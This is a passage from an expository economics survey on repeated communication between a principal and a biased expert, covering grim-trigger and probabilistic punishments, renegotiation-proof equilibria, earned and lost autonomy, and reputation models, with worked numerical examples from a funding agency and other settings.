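Suppose first that the expert knows the state exactly and the principal learns it soon after acting. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2026) describes the obvious strategy with the proverb "Fool me once, shame on you. Fool me twice, shame on me." The expert tells the truth and the principal acts on it, but after a single lie the principal ignores her forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger.

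On the sliding scale with *b* = 0.1, honesty costs the expert 0.01 per period. By exaggerating once she could get exactly what she wants and lose nothing that period. But the principal would then discover the lie and choose 0.5 from then on, which would cost her 0.093 per period. She therefore stays honest if

0.01 ≤ 0.093δ,

which only requires a discount factor above 0.11. With a bias of 0.5, honesty costs her 0.25 per period and babbling costs 0.333, so δ has to be at least 0.75. In both cases the principal loses nothing, and never has to carry out the threat.

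The principal doesn't have to commit to the threat in advance, because babbling is always an equilibrium. The two parties' strategies therefore form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning each remains a best response to the other after any history, including one that contains a lie.

Results like this are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the idea long before anyone published a proof. Under the standard version, if the players are patient enough and can see what has happened, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the minimum the other can force on them. For the principal, that minimum is what it gets by deciding alone. The first best is therefore possible however biased the expert is. Many worse outcomes are possible too, and the theorem doesn't predict which will occur.

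Meng (2021), in *On the value of repetition for communication games*, worked out which payoffs are possible as the parties become very patient, when a new state arises each period, and studied how quickly payoffs approach those limits. The principal in that model responds to the history of reports and to public random draws, so it has less information than a principal who learns the truth afterwards. Margaria and Smolin (2017), in *Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders*, proved a similar theorem for one or more experts whose motives don't depend on the state and whose information changes gradually.

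A theorem about the limit as the discount factor approaches 1 does not establish what a principal should do when the discount factor is 0.9 and the expert is sometimes wrong.

### Punishing an expert who can be wrong

In the funding example, the expert's signal is wrong a quarter of the time. Even if she is honest, a third of the projects she recommends will turn out bad. If the principal stopped listening after the first failure, it would soon lose an honest adviser.

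Fonseca proposes a softer rule called the Almost-Unforgiving Information Transmission mechanism. The principal starts by funding whatever the expert recommends. If a funded project turns out bad, the principal holds a public lottery and, with probability ε, never funds anything again. Otherwise it carries on as before. The principal needs to see the quality of funded projects only, which helps because an agency rarely finds out how a rejected project would have gone.

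To find the right ε, take an expert with λ = 0, who cares only about getting projects funded. Let *V* be her average payoff per period while the principal is still following her. If she is honest, she gets a project funded with probability 0.45, and she brings the arrangement to an end with probability 0.15ε. So

*V* = (1 − δ) × 0.45 + δ(1 − 0.15ε)*V*.

Now suppose she gets a "no" signal. An honest report earns her nothing today and leaves her with δ*V*. A lie gets the project funded, which is worth 1 − δ today, but the project is bad with probability 9/11. The lie therefore lowers her expected future payoff by δ × (9/11)ε*V*, and she tells the truth if

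δ × (9/11)ε*V* ≥ 1 − δ.

Solving the first equation for *V* and substituting it into this condition gives

ε ≥ (55/12) × (1 − δ)/δ.

With δ = 0.9, the smallest ε that works is about 0.51. The principal has no reason to go higher, because a larger ε would end the relationship sooner without improving the expert's advice. The expert is always willing to report a "yes" signal. Since ε can't exceed 1, the rule needs a discount factor δ of at least 0.82.

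In symbols, for any alignment below the threshold of 0.61, Fonseca's formula is

ε = (1 − δ)[(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − 2λ)*p*(1 − *q*)] / [δ*q*(1 − *q*)(2*p* − 1)].

The principal earns the first best, *p* + *q* − 1, until the punishment starts, and nothing afterwards. Its average payoff is

(1 − δ)(*p* + *q* − 1) / [1 − δ + δε(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)],

which comes to 0.015/0.169, or about 0.089 per period. That is 59 percent of the first best. If the principal stopped after the first failure every time, it would get only 0.064.

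A better-aligned expert needs a weaker threat:

| Alignment λ | Chance of stopping after a failure (δ = 0.9) | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.089 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.133 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.148 |

Without seeing the results, the principal got only about 0.05 from the same expert, so the second row shows how much the feedback is worth.

### Why honest experts get punished

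At δ = 0.9 the punishment isn't very rare, although Fonseca describes it as extreme but rare. With λ = 0, an honest expert lasts about 13 periods on average, and there is a 55 percent chance that the principal stops funding within the first ten. The expert never lies under this rule, so the principal only ever punishes experts who told the truth.

The principal knows this when it punishes her, but if it forgave every failure, she would recommend every project. Punishment can deter her from lying because lying makes failure more likely. A project she recommends after a "yes" signal fails one time in three, while one she recommends after a "no" fails nine times in eleven.

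The same reasoning shows why no rule can reach the first best with such an expert. To reach it, the principal would have to fund a project after every "yes" signal and reject one after every "no", whatever had happened before. An honest expert could have any run of failures that a liar could, so the principal would have to keep following her advice after all of them. A lie would then go unpunished, so an expert below the alignment threshold would always tell it.

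This argument depends on the expert being fallible. If her signal were always right, a failure would prove that she had lied. The principal could then stop listening after the first failure, and would get the first best from any expert with a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + *q*), which is 0.71 here. Fonseca proves that payoffs change smoothly as accuracy approaches 100 percent. When signals are right 95 percent of the time, an expert with λ = 0 gives the principal a payoff of about 0.32, out of a possible 0.35.

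For an expert who is biased towards rejecting projects, Fonseca proposes reversing the threat. If the expert recommends rejecting a project that turns out to be good, the principal may commit to funding every project from then on. This threat is harder to use, because the principal has to learn whether the projects it turned down were good. A drug regulator, for example, would have to find out whether a drug it had kept off the market would have worked.

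### Is this the best rule?

The main theorem in the April 2026 version of Fonseca's paper states that no other rule gives the principal a higher payoff, provided δ is high enough for ε to be at most 1, but a comparison with quotas contradicts this. Fonseca also claims that the principal's payoff rises with δ, which the paper's own formulas contradict.

Start with patience. The formula for ε contains the factor (1 − δ)/δ. When it is substituted into the payoff formula, every δ cancels, leaving

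(*p* + *q* − 1) / {1 + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − 2λ)*p*(1 − *q*)]/[*q*(2*p* − 1)]}.

With λ = 0, this is 0.15/1.6875 = 0.089, whether δ is 0.9 or 0.999. More patient parties can use a smaller ε, so the punishment comes later, but they also care more about what happens later, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Temporary bans may make this easier to see. The principal could stop funding for a fixed number of periods after every failure, instead of drawing lots over whether to stop permanently. Both parties get nothing during a ban, so each cares only about how much it reduces the value of the future. With δ = 0.9, a ban of seven periods keeps an expert with λ = 0 honest, and the principal gets 0.088. (Temporary bans do as well as the lottery, apart from the need to round to a whole number of periods, contrary to Fonseca's claim that they are strictly worse.) When the parties are extremely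 patient, the ban has to last about 4.6 periods on average. An honest expert fails about once every 6.7 periods in which the principal follows her, so the principal follows her 59 percent of the time, and more patience doesn't change that share.

Quotas improve with patience. With λ = 0.3 and perfectly patient parties, a quota of 45 fundings in 100 yields 0.131 per project, compared with 0.111 under the threat. The theorem requires δ below 1, so it doesn't cover perfect patience, but it does cover the discounted quota, which gives the principal about 0.136 when δ = 0.99. With λ = 0, the discounted quota already beats the threat at δ = 0.9, by 0.105 to 0.089, if an indifferent expert tells the truth, as Fonseca assumes. These comparisons aren't in the paper, but they show that the theorem can't be right as stated.

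The mistake is probably in a step of the proof that limits what the principal can promise the expert. The worst future the principal can give her is no funding, which is worth 0. The proof assumes the best future is the one she gets under Fonseca's rule, which is worth 0.267. But the principal can commit to any rule, including one that funds every project, which an expert with λ = 0 would value at 1. The principal makes exactly this commitment under Fonseca's rule for the opposite bias.

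If the limit of 0.267 were correct, the theorem would hold for this expert. Each project funded after a "yes" signal is worth 1 to her and an expected ⅓ to the principal, and funding after a "no" costs the principal money. So a rule that gives her 0.267 can give the principal at most a third of that, or 0.089. The principal can get more only by funding more projects.

It can use them to reward an honest "no". Suppose the principal keeps a running balance, equal to the discounted share of future projects it has promised to fund. It starts at 0.40. With δ = 0.9, the balance rises to 0.426 if the expert says "no". It falls to 0.383 if she says "yes" and the project succeeds, and to 0.299 if the project fails. After a "no" signal, honesty is worth 0.9 × 0.426 = 0.3834 to an expert with λ = 0. A lie is worth

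0.1 + 0.9 × [(2/11) × 0.383 + (9/11) × 0.299] = 0.3829,

so she tells the truth. The principal goes on adjusting the balance in the same way, with a lottery when it gets too close to 0 or 1 for the full adjustment. At 0 it never funds anything again, and at 1 it funds everything. Its payoff is above 0.10, which beats the threat at the same discount factor.

An honest expert can still end up with nothing under this arrangement, but only after a run of bad results, and she can build up credit beforehand. The drawback is that the principal sometimes funds projects it knows to be weak.

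The threat's advantage over a quota or a running balance is that the principal can carry it out without commitment. Once the principal has stopped listening, it expects to lose 0.20 if it funds a typical project, so it prefers to reject them all. While it is still listening, it wants to fund exactly the projects that an honest expert recommends. The arrangement is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium.

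This advantage disappears if more than half of the projects are good. A principal that ignored the expert would then want to fund every project, which is what the expert wants. To threaten her with no funding, the principal would have to commit to rejecting projects that it expected to be worthwhile.

### When both sides would rather cancel the punishment

Even a subgame perfect threat may not be believable if the parties can talk about it. Suppose a funded project has failed and the lottery calls for punishing the expert. Both parties get nothing if the punishment goes ahead, but if they agree to carry on as before, an expert with λ = 0 expects 0.267 per period and the principal expects 0.089. The principal also knows that the expert did nothing wrong. But an expert who always expects forgiveness will recommend every project, and the principal will then be right to ignore her.

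Kivinen and Kuzmics compare this to a parent who has warned a child that one lie will end all trust between them, but who doesn't want to carry out the threat. Their main example is an elected politician who depends on a long-serving official. The politician can't fire the official and wouldn't want to, because nobody else knows as much. This assumption is important because a principal who could easily replace the expert would lose little by dropping her, so the expert would have less to bargain with.

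Kivinen and Kuzmics use a test that Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed in 1989. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if, whatever has happened so far, no other point in the same plan would be better for both parties. The grim trigger fails this test because, after a lie, both would prefer to return to the start of the plan.

The test is lenient because it compares only the futures that the plan itself contains. Two parties who babble forever pass it, even though both could do better under a different plan. Game theorists disagree about how to make it stricter. The leniency strengthens a result about what the principal cannot achieve, since a stricter test would rule out more equilibria and couldn't help the principal.

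To pass, a punishment has to hurt the expert without hurting the principal. If the agreement normally gives the expert *v*ₑ and the principal *v*ₚ, then during the punishment the principal must get at least *v*ₚ, and the expert must get less than *v*ₑ even if she responds in the way that suits her best. The principal may also be tempted to break the agreement, so there must be a punishment for the principal that meets the same two conditions with the roles reversed. These conditions are also sufficient when the parties are patient enough, provided that *v*ₑ and *v*ₚ are each above the minimum that party can be held to.

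The main theorem is that the principal's payoff in such an equilibrium is always some distance below the first best, and that patience can't close the gap. To see why, suppose an agreement gave the principal almost the first best. The principal would then have to get almost the first best during a punishment too, which is possible only if it acts on nearly every message as if it were true. But an expert who faces such a principal can lie and get nearly as much as she could from one who believed everything, which is more than she gets for being honest. The punishment would therefore leave her no worse off and couldn't deter her from lying.

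The theorem needs only two conditions besides some technical ones. The expert must sometimes have a reason to lie to a trusting principal, and the principal must have a single best action in each state, different from its best action in every other state. Kivinen and Kuzmics give an example in which the second condition fails because the principal has two equally good responses to each state, one of which the expert hates. The principal can then punish her by switching to that response without making itself worse off, and it gets the first best.

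### What a believable punishment costs

Their simplest application is a yes/no game. The politician asks a question and gets 1 for acting on the true answer and 0 otherwise, while the official always wants the action that goes with "yes". Suppose the true answer is "no" with probability 2/3, which is then also the probability of conflict. A politician who ignores the official gets 2/3, and one who uses a grim trigger could get the full payoff of 1. But in a renegotiation-proof equilibrium, the politician's payoff must be below 5/6.

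To get close to 5/6, the politician lets the official win some of the time. The official always tells the truth. The politician always acts on a "yes", and acts on a "no" three times in four. The remaining quarter of the time, the politician does what the official wants anyway. The politician is therefore right with probability

1/3 + (2/3) × (3/4) = 5/6.

If the official lies, the politician starts making mistakes in the other direction, always acting on a "no" but acting on a "yes" only half the time. The official goes on telling the truth during the punishment. The politician is then right with probability 2/3 + (1/3) × (1/2), which is again 5/6, so has no reason to cancel it. But the official, who normally gets a favoured action half the time, now gets one only a sixth of the time. Even by answering "yes" to everything, the official could do no better than half. (The exact payoff of 5/6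 is out of reach because the punishment must leave a lying official strictly worse off.)

The politician must also keep to the bargain by sometimes taking an action that the official has just shown to be wrong. If the politician refuses, the official exaggerates for a while, and the politician has to follow the exaggerated advice before they return to the bargain.

Writing α for the probability of conflict, the politician's payoff must be below

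1 − α(1 − α)/(2 − α).

This limit is lowest, at about 0.83, when α is 0.59, and it approaches 1 when conflict is very rare or almost certain. Without the threat of renegotiation, a patient politician could get 1 at any α.

The same conditions give a limit for the funding example, with the expert's signal as the state and λ = 0. Normally the principal funds every "yes" and a share ν of the "no" projects, which gives the expert 0.45 + 0.55ν and the principal 0.15 − 0.35ν. To punish her, it funds only a share γ of the projects she recommends and none of the others. It then gets 0.15γ, and she can get γ by recommending everything. The punishment works only if

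γ < 0.45 + 0.55ν and 0.15γ ≥ 0.15 − 0.35ν.

Both can hold only if ν is above 0.19, so the principal's payoff must be below about 0.083. The limit under Fonseca's threat was 0.089, so ruling out renegotiation lowers the principal's limit only slightly in this example. But the expert does much better, getting 0.555 at the limit, up from 0.267, because the principal has to keep her satisfied instead of leaving her with nothing.

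### Compromise on the sliding scale

On the sliding scale, the parties compromise on the action. The expert reports the state truthfully, and the principal chooses θ + *kb*, where *k* is a share between 0 and 1. The principal loses (*kb*)² and the expert loses ((1 − *k*)*b*)². Kivinen and Kuzmics show that *k* must be below one half in any efficient renegotiation-proof equilibrium, so the compromise always favours the principal, though *k* can't be too close to zero.

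The best punishment is a cap, under which the principal follows any report up to some level *x* and chooses *x* if the report is higher. If the expert tells the truth, the principal is exactly right in states below *x* and loses (1 − *x*)³/3 on average. An expert who minimizes her own loss exaggerates by *b*. She then gets the action she wants until her report reaches the cap, and loses (1 − *x* + *b*)³/3 on average, as long as *x* is at least *b*. The cap hurts her more than it hurts the principal because she wants higher actions.

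With *b* = 0.1, the principal does best with *k* just above 0.31, so it chooses about 0.03 more than the state. During a punishment it stops believing reports above 0.86. Its average loss is about 0.001 in both cases. Solving the same equations for other biases gives the smallest losses that very patient parties can approach:

| Bias *b* | One conversation | Best cap | Renegotiation-proof repeated advice |
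|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0087 | 0.0010 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.029 | 0.0028 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.0084 |
| Extremely large | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.0169 |

Even in the last row, the principal still gets about 80 percent of the possible gain. An expert with a very large bias would gain more from lying, but she would also lose more when the principal caps its actions. As her bias grows without limit, the amount the principal adds to the true state approaches about 0.13.

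Kivinen and Kuzmics also study an expert who always wants a higher action, whatever the state. The principal again sets the action at the true state plus a fixed premium, which depends on how much the state varies. Capping the action hurts the principal more when very high states are common, so the principal has to give the expert a larger premium in normal times to make the punishment worth carrying out. More volatility therefore helps the expert and hurts the principal. If the state has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and fairly heavy tails, the principal's smallest possible loss is about a quarter of what it would lose by deciding alone. Under a grim trigger, volatility wouldn't affect the best payoff a patient principal could get.

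So the principal need not lose much by giving up the harshest threats, but a good relationship then requires it to give some ground in normal times. It can threaten to take that ground back, whereas a principal that insists on getting its own way in every decision can only threaten to end the relationship, which both parties would want to restore. Kivinen and Kuzmics suggest that a national government may likewise have to approve some local projects it doesn't quite want if it expects local governments to report honestly what their projects are worth.

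### What the parties have to observe

These equilibria require a lot of information. In their main model, Kivinen and Kuzmics assume that after each period both parties see each other's whole strategy, including what the expert would have said in states that didn't occur. They admit that this is unlikely to hold in practice, and examine what happens if the parties see only the actual state, message and action. Their main model also assumes that each state is independent of earlier ones.

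The main theorem holds unchanged because its proof doesn't use the stronger assumption. The results for the sliding scale and for the expert who always wants more also hold, because each party's plan involves no randomness, so a single observation is enough to reveal a departure from it.

The yes/no game is harder because the politician is supposed to act on a "no" three times in four, and one decision doesn't show whether the politician is choosing at random with those odds. The parties can replace the lottery with a fixed sequence, such as three decisions one way and then one the other, but their prospects then vary slightly as they move through it. At some points during a punishment, both might gain a little by starting again. Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore use a weaker test, under which at least one party would gain less than some tiny amount from renegotiating. This is reasonable if renegotiating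 has a small cost.

All of these versions still assume that the true state comes out. In the funding example, the principal learns whether a project was good but never learns what signal the expert received. The upper limit of 0.083 still applies, because the proof behind it works with any kind of feedback. But the principal may not be able to get close to it, since it would sometimes have to punish an honest expert for bad luck. (Kivinen and Kuzmics say that the state in Fonseca's model is persistent. In the April 2026 version, each project's quality is independent of the last, so the two models are closer than that description suggests.)

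A principal could also make the grim trigger more believable by making it harder to renegotiate. An agency could publish a rule that it drops a reviewer after a certain record of failures, and leave the decision to staff who can't make exceptions, even for a sincere apology. Other arrangements don't depend on the principal's resolve. If an expert advises a series of clients who each see her record, for instance, no single client can erase it.

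## Autonomy that is earned and lost

A principal can promise the expert more freedom in the future, as well as threaten to stop listening. The running balance described in the last section does both, in effect rewarding the expert with future decisions instead of money. Several papers work out how a principal should manage such a balance. In most of them, the expert eventually has complete freedom or none.

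Let *U* be the average payoff per period that the principal has promised the expert. The principal delivers part of it today and the rest later, so

*U* = (1 − δ) × (her expected payoff today) + δ × (the promise she expects to hold tomorrow).

As with the running balance, the expert is promised less after a project is funded than after she holds back. The difference is just large enough to make her willing to turn down a project the principal doesn't want.

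### An entitlement to projects in a row

Guo and Hörner (2020), in *Dynamic Allocation without Money*, find the best such rule for a principal with full commitment. In each period, a good is worth either *h* or *l* to the expert, and only the expert knows which. The good costs *c*, which is between *l* and *h*, so the principal wants to supply it only when the value is high. The expert always wants it, and the principal never learns what it was worth. Guo and Hörner compare this to a hospital ward, where patients like a nurse's attention whether or not they urgently need it.

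Apart from a change of units, the funding example is a special case. With λ = 0.3, a project is worth 0.80 to the expert after a "yes" signal, 0.51 after a "no", and 0.64 on average. With δ = 0.9, the principal does best to promise her about 0.32 per period at the start. If she recommends a project, the principal funds it and her promise falls to

(0.32 − 0.1 × 0.64)/0.9 = 0.284.

If she turns it down, her promise rises to 0.341. After a "no" signal, honesty is worth 0.9 × 0.341 = 0.307. A lie is worth 0.1 × 0.51 + 0.9 × 0.284, which is also 0.307, so she has no reason to lie. After a "yes" signal, she strictly prefers to recommend the project.

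Guo and Hörner describe the promise as a number of units that the expert can claim in a row with no questions asked. A promise of 0.32 entitles her to about 6.6 projects, meaning six for certain and a seventh with probability 0.6. If she claims one, she has 5.6 left. If she passes, she has about 7.2.

Under a discounted quota, an expert who passes up a project gets a whole extra one later, adjusted for the delay. But a typical future project is worth more to her than a weak one today, so 0.51/0.64 of a project, or about 80 percent, is enough to compensate her. Giving her only that much makes her entitlement fluctuate less and take longer to reach an extreme. The principal then gets about 0.119 per period, compared with 0.105 under the discounted quota. With δ = 0.99, the figures are 0.140 and 0.136.

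The principal funds exactly the right projects until the entitlement gets close to one of its limits. Once it falls below about 2.2 projects, it shrinks even when the expert passes, and she is certain to end up with nothing. Ten passes in a row from the start would make the entitlement infinite, and the principal would then fund everything forever. From any starting point, a long enough run of strong or weak projects leads to one of these extremes, and such a run is bound to come eventually. Reaching an extreme typically takes 10 to 20 projects with δ = 0.9 and a few hundred with δ = 0.99.

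Under the best rule, and with independent values, the odds of ending with nothing rather than complete freedom are

[(*c* − *l*)/*l*] / [(*h* − *c*)/*h*].

The numerator is what the principal loses for each unit of value it gives the expert through weak projects, and the denominator is what it gains for each unit it gives her through strong ones. In the funding example these are 1.25 and 0.42, so the odds are three to one. Neither patience nor the proportion of strong projects affects the odds. With a better-aligned expert, λ = 0.5, they rise to seven to one, because weak projects please her so little that the principal loses more for each unit of value it gives her through them.

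### When today's value predicts tomorrow's

The entitlement's advantage over a quota grows when values persist. In Guo and Hörner's two-period example, a good costs 2.25 and is worth 3 or 1 to the expert. The two values are equally likely at first, and the second period repeats the first with probability κ. Neither party discounts the future. Under a quota of one unit, an expert with a low value waits and takes the second unit for certain. But giving her the second unit only with probability 1/(3 − 2κ) is enough to make her wait. With κ = 0.5, this raises the principal's payoff from 0.25 to 0.31. With κ = 0.8, a quota is worse for the principal than supplying nothing, but the entitlement still gives him a payoff of 0.07.

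Over a longer horizon, the principal adds the expert's reward to the end of the expert's entitlement. The expert knows that the next few units will probably have a low value too, but today's value is a poor guide to the value of distant units, so fewer of those are enough to persuade her to wait.

Even so, persistence hurts the principal, who has to promise more for each act of restraint, so the entitlement reaches an extreme sooner. If the value never changes, future units do not work as an incentive. If the value alternates perfectly between high and low, the principal can achieve the first best by letting the expert choose between all the odd periods and all the even ones.

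Persistence can help the principal when the expert's motives are state-independent. In *Dynamic delegation* (2022), the principal uses persistence to learn from such an expert, but the expert's incentives prevent the principal from raising both current and future actions in response to good news. *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (2026) considers a similar expert but relies on public information that arrives after some decisions and before others.

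### Rewarding a department for hiring

Sometimes the expert is biased against acting. In *The Dean and The Chair*, Martellini and Menzio (2023) study a university dean who relies on a department chair to judge job applicants from a group the chair is biased against. The dean values an applicant at *x*, which averages zero, and the chair values the same applicant at *x* − η. Only the chair sees *x*, and the dean can commit to a rule.

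The best rule raises the chair's promised payoff after each hire and lowers it after each rejection. If *V*₁ is the promise after a hire and *V*₀ the promise after a rejection, the chair hires anyone whose quality exceeds

*R* = η − [δ/(1 − δ)](*V*₁ − *V*₀).

Suppose *x* is uniform between −1 and 1, η = 0.6 and δ = 0.9. Left alone, the chair hires only applicants with *x* above 0.6, which is worth 0.16 per period to the dean. Hiring everyone with *x* above zero would be worth 0.25. A gap of 0.02 between the two promises lowers the chair's standard to 0.42 and raises the dean's payoff in that period to 0.21.

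If the promise falls low enough, the dean may take over permanently and hire every applicant. This is worth nothing to the dean on average but is the worst outcome for the chair. Martellini and Menzio show that this rule is better than full delegation, direct control and yearly hiring quotas, provided the bias is large enough that the dean doesn't prefer to leave the chair alone. In the uniform example, a bias above 0.5 is sufficient. They assume that one of the functions in their analysis is strictly concave, which was true in most of their simulations.

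Permanent takeover is always possible, but the chair can never earn permanent freedom. A chair with complete freedom is indifferent about an applicant of quality 0.6, whom the dean very much wants to hire. A tiny incentive to hire such applicants barely hurts the chair, so the dean always keeps one in place. The chair's promise therefore never settles at complete freedom, and the dean should eventually take over. Guo and Hörner's expert can earn permanent freedom because only two values are possible, which rules out borderline cases.

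### When nobody can promise forever

In the funding example, the principal loses 0.20 per period by granting permanent freedom, so would grant it only if committed to doing so. Lipnowski and Ramos (2018) study what happens without commitment in *Repeated Delegation*. In each period, the principal either freezes funding or lets the expert decide whether to adopt a project. The expert wants to adopt every project.

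The principal can always stop funding and get zero, so it won't keep a promise that leaves it with less. In the funding example, it gets zero if it funds every strong project and three sevenths of the weak ones. That policy is worth 0.48 to the expert, compared with 0.64 for permanent freedom, so she won't believe any promise worth more than 0.48 to her.

The principal can still carry out a threat to end funding permanently, so the expert can lose her freedom for good and can never be sure of keeping it. Strong projects use up what the principal has promised her just as weak ones do, so a long run of strong projects can leave an honest expert with nothing.

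Lipnowski and Ramos call the best arrangement a "Dynamic Capital Budget" and show that it has two regimes. An expert who shows restraint today is allowed some bad projects later, but her autonomy inevitably shrinks. They suggest that this describes the life of an organisation, which as it matures "generates lower revenue at a higher yield", taking on fewer but better projects.

*Power Dynamics in Organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) also assumes no commitment, but in its model the expert can end up with permanent power. A manager has to approve projects without knowing which ones are available, and relies on a subordinate who has favourites. The manager gives the subordinate more say after recommendations that benefit the firm and less after those that don't. As Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017) explains, the subordinate eventually gets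 either full discretion or none. The manager delays full discretion as long as possible, because a subordinate who already has it no longer needs to please the manager.

A manager who broke such a promise would lose the subordinate's cooperation, and the subordinate might leave. That prospect deters the manager only if the firm still benefits from the projects the subordinate likes. It wouldn't be a deterrent in the funding example, because an unrestrained expert is worse than no expert.

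Powell's example is the Sears mail-order catalogue. It had once brought in much of the company's revenue, and its division had gained so much power that Sears kept the catalogue going long after analysts called for its closure. The story fits the model, but it doesn't establish that Sears kept the catalogue because of past promises rather than inertia or internal politics. The model could also explain why similar firms can be organised differently and continue to perform differently, since firms that started with the same rule may have had different luck with their early projects.

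### Relationships that don't drift

The principal doesn't need to keep an account of the freedom each expert has earned if experts don't stay long enough to use it. In Alonso and Matouschek (2004), *Relational Delegation*, a long-lived principal meets a new expert every period, and everyone learns the state after each decision. Each expert can see how the principal treated the previous ones. If the principal overrules an expert it had promised to follow, later experts give it only the vague advice they would give in a one-off conversation.

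This is often enough to replace formal commitment. On the sliding scale with *b* = 0.1, the principal can gain at most 0.01 by overruling an expert who stays below the best cap. Afterwards it loses 0.031 per period instead of 0.0087. It therefore keeps its promise if

0.01 ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × 0.022,

which requires a discount factor of only about 0.31.

A less patient principal has to restrict the experts to a short menu. With δ = 0.2, for example, it can offer three budgets, 0.12, 0.35 and 0.78. Each is 0.05 more than it would choose after hearing the expert's recommendation, so overruling her would gain it only 0.0025. Its expected loss is 0.018, compared with 0.031 from plain talk. Alonso and Matouschek compare such menus to a dean's rule that a department may hire two junior professors or one senior one, but not three juniors, even in a year with unusually good junior candidates.

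Voluntary payments also remove the need for an account. In *Relational Communication* (Kolotilin and Li, 2019), the same expert and principal meet every period and can pay each other at any point, but no contract enforces the payments and the principal never learns the state. The expert can make her advice believable by paying more when she makes a higher claim.

Suppose the parties on the sliding scale agree on the action θ + 0.05, halfway between what each wants. An expert who exaggerates slightly gains about 0.1 for each unit of exaggeration, so she tells the truth if she has to pay 0.1 times the state she reports. A report of 0.4 costs her 0.04, and she pays 0.05 on average. The principal can pay her that average in advance to offset it, which leaves each of them with an expected loss of 0.0025. Paying for honesty was much more expensive in Krishna and Morgan's model, because money there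 could only go to the expert.

Kolotilin and Li find that complete honesty is possible at any level of patience. But the principal, once informed, may take the action it prefers rather than the agreed one, and sometimes the best remedy is for the expert to reveal less. Suppose an ideologue who knows what voters want advises a politician on how far to loosen gun laws. The politician follows the voters, while the adviser always wants looser laws and cares little about popularity. They disagree most when loosening the laws is very unpopular, so in those cases the adviser reveals only that the state is in some low range, and the politician reacts less sharply. On the sliding scale, both parties respond equally to the state, so hiding information doesn't help.

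| Model | What the principal observes | Who can commit | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Hörner | The expert's reports | The principal | Complete freedom or none |
| Martellini and Menzio | Whether the chair hires | The principal | The principal takes over |
| Lipnowski and Ramos | Whether the expert adopts a project | Nobody | The expert loses her autonomy |
| Li and colleagues | Whether the chosen project benefits the firm | Nobody | Complete freedom or none |
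| Alonso and Matouschek | The state, after each decision | Nobody | The same limits for every expert |
| Kolotilin and Li | Messages and payments, but not the state | Nobody | The same arrangement every period |

### Flaw or price?

With δ = 0.9, after 30 projects the funding agency will probably be either following the expert's every recommendation or ignoring her. The agency accepts these outcomes in exchange for good decisions early on, even though a fresh start would by then be better for it than either. It expects 0.119 per period from the whole arrangement, compared with about 0.05 if it keeps the same expert honest with periods of silence. Using periods of silence never drifts toward either extreme, but it wastes projects from the beginning.

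Guo and Hörner attribute the drift to the lack of payments. A payment settles a promise at once, whereas promises of future projects accumulate until they reach a limit. Payments help less if the principal can pay the expert but not charge her. In that case, the principal makes no payments when *c* − *l* is less than *l*, because it loses less by supplying an unneeded unit than by paying her to go without it.

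*Relational Influence* (Rantakari, 2016) describes another way to keep a relationship steady without money. The expert is honest because she fears losing influence, and the principal rewards her by approving mediocre projects more often than it would like. If the rule is the same in every period, the principal makes this concession for as long as the relationship lasts.

One of the two extremes is easier to escape than the other. A principal that can find a new expert loses little when the old one runs out of projects. The newcomer starts with a new entitlement, and the old expert still gets nothing, so the threat that kept her honest still holds. But replacing an expert who has earned permanent freedom would break the promise that made her hold back.

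Renegotiation has a similar effect when the principal can't replace the expert. It rules out leaving her with nothing, so what she is promised rises again whenever it falls to some minimum. However, she would never agree to give up permanent freedom, and in Guo and Hörner's model that becomes the only outcome in which the relationship can settle.

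## Reputation when motives or skill are unknown

The principal often doesn't know what an expert wants, so it can't calculate how strong a threat or how large an entitlement she needs. A new reviewer may share the agency's aims or may be promoting her own field, and the agency can judge only from what she says and how her advice turns out. Her reputation is the probability the principal assigns to her being the right sort of expert. Because reputation affects her later influence or pay, caring about it can make a dishonest expert tell the truth, but it can also make an honest one lie.

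### Friend or enemy

In Sobel's 1985 model, the expert is either a friend, who wants what the principal wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The expert knows the state exactly, and the principal learns it after acting. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy can deceive the principal only once, because the principal then discovers the lie and never believes her again.

Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the principal loses the squared distance between its action and the state, and an enemy gains whatever the principal loses. There are two decisions, and the principal starts out 80 percent sure that the expert is a friend. At the second decision, an enemy lies because she no longer needs her reputation. If the state is 0, she says 1, the principal chooses 0.8, and she gains 0.8², or 0.64. If the principal had already caught her lying, it would choose 0.5 and she would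 gain only 0.25. A clean record is therefore worth 0.39 to her.

At the first decision, lying to a principal who fully believed her would gain her 1. She prefers to wait if the first decision is less than 39 percent as important as the second. Otherwise she lies with some probability *z*. If *r* is the expert's reputation beforehand, a true report raises it to

*r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *z*)].

| Importance of second decision relative to first | Chance that an enemy lies at first | Reputation after a true report |
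|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0.96 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0% | 0.80 |

In the last row, the true report is no evidence that the expert is a friend, because an enemy would also have told the truth. A perfect record of true reports on small matters is therefore least reassuring when a much more important one is coming.

An enemy can keep lying for longer if honest experts sometimes make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to insiders and market gurus whose information is sometimes wrong. Suppose the expert's signal is right 75 percent of the time and an enemy always reports the opposite of what she sees. A wrong report then lowers a reputation from 0.80 to only 0.57, and one correct report brings it back to 0.80. Opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever being certain whether they are honest.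 Benabou and Laroque conclude that when honesty is hard to verify, restrictions on insiders' trading may be needed to keep prices informative.

### Why an unbiased expert might lie

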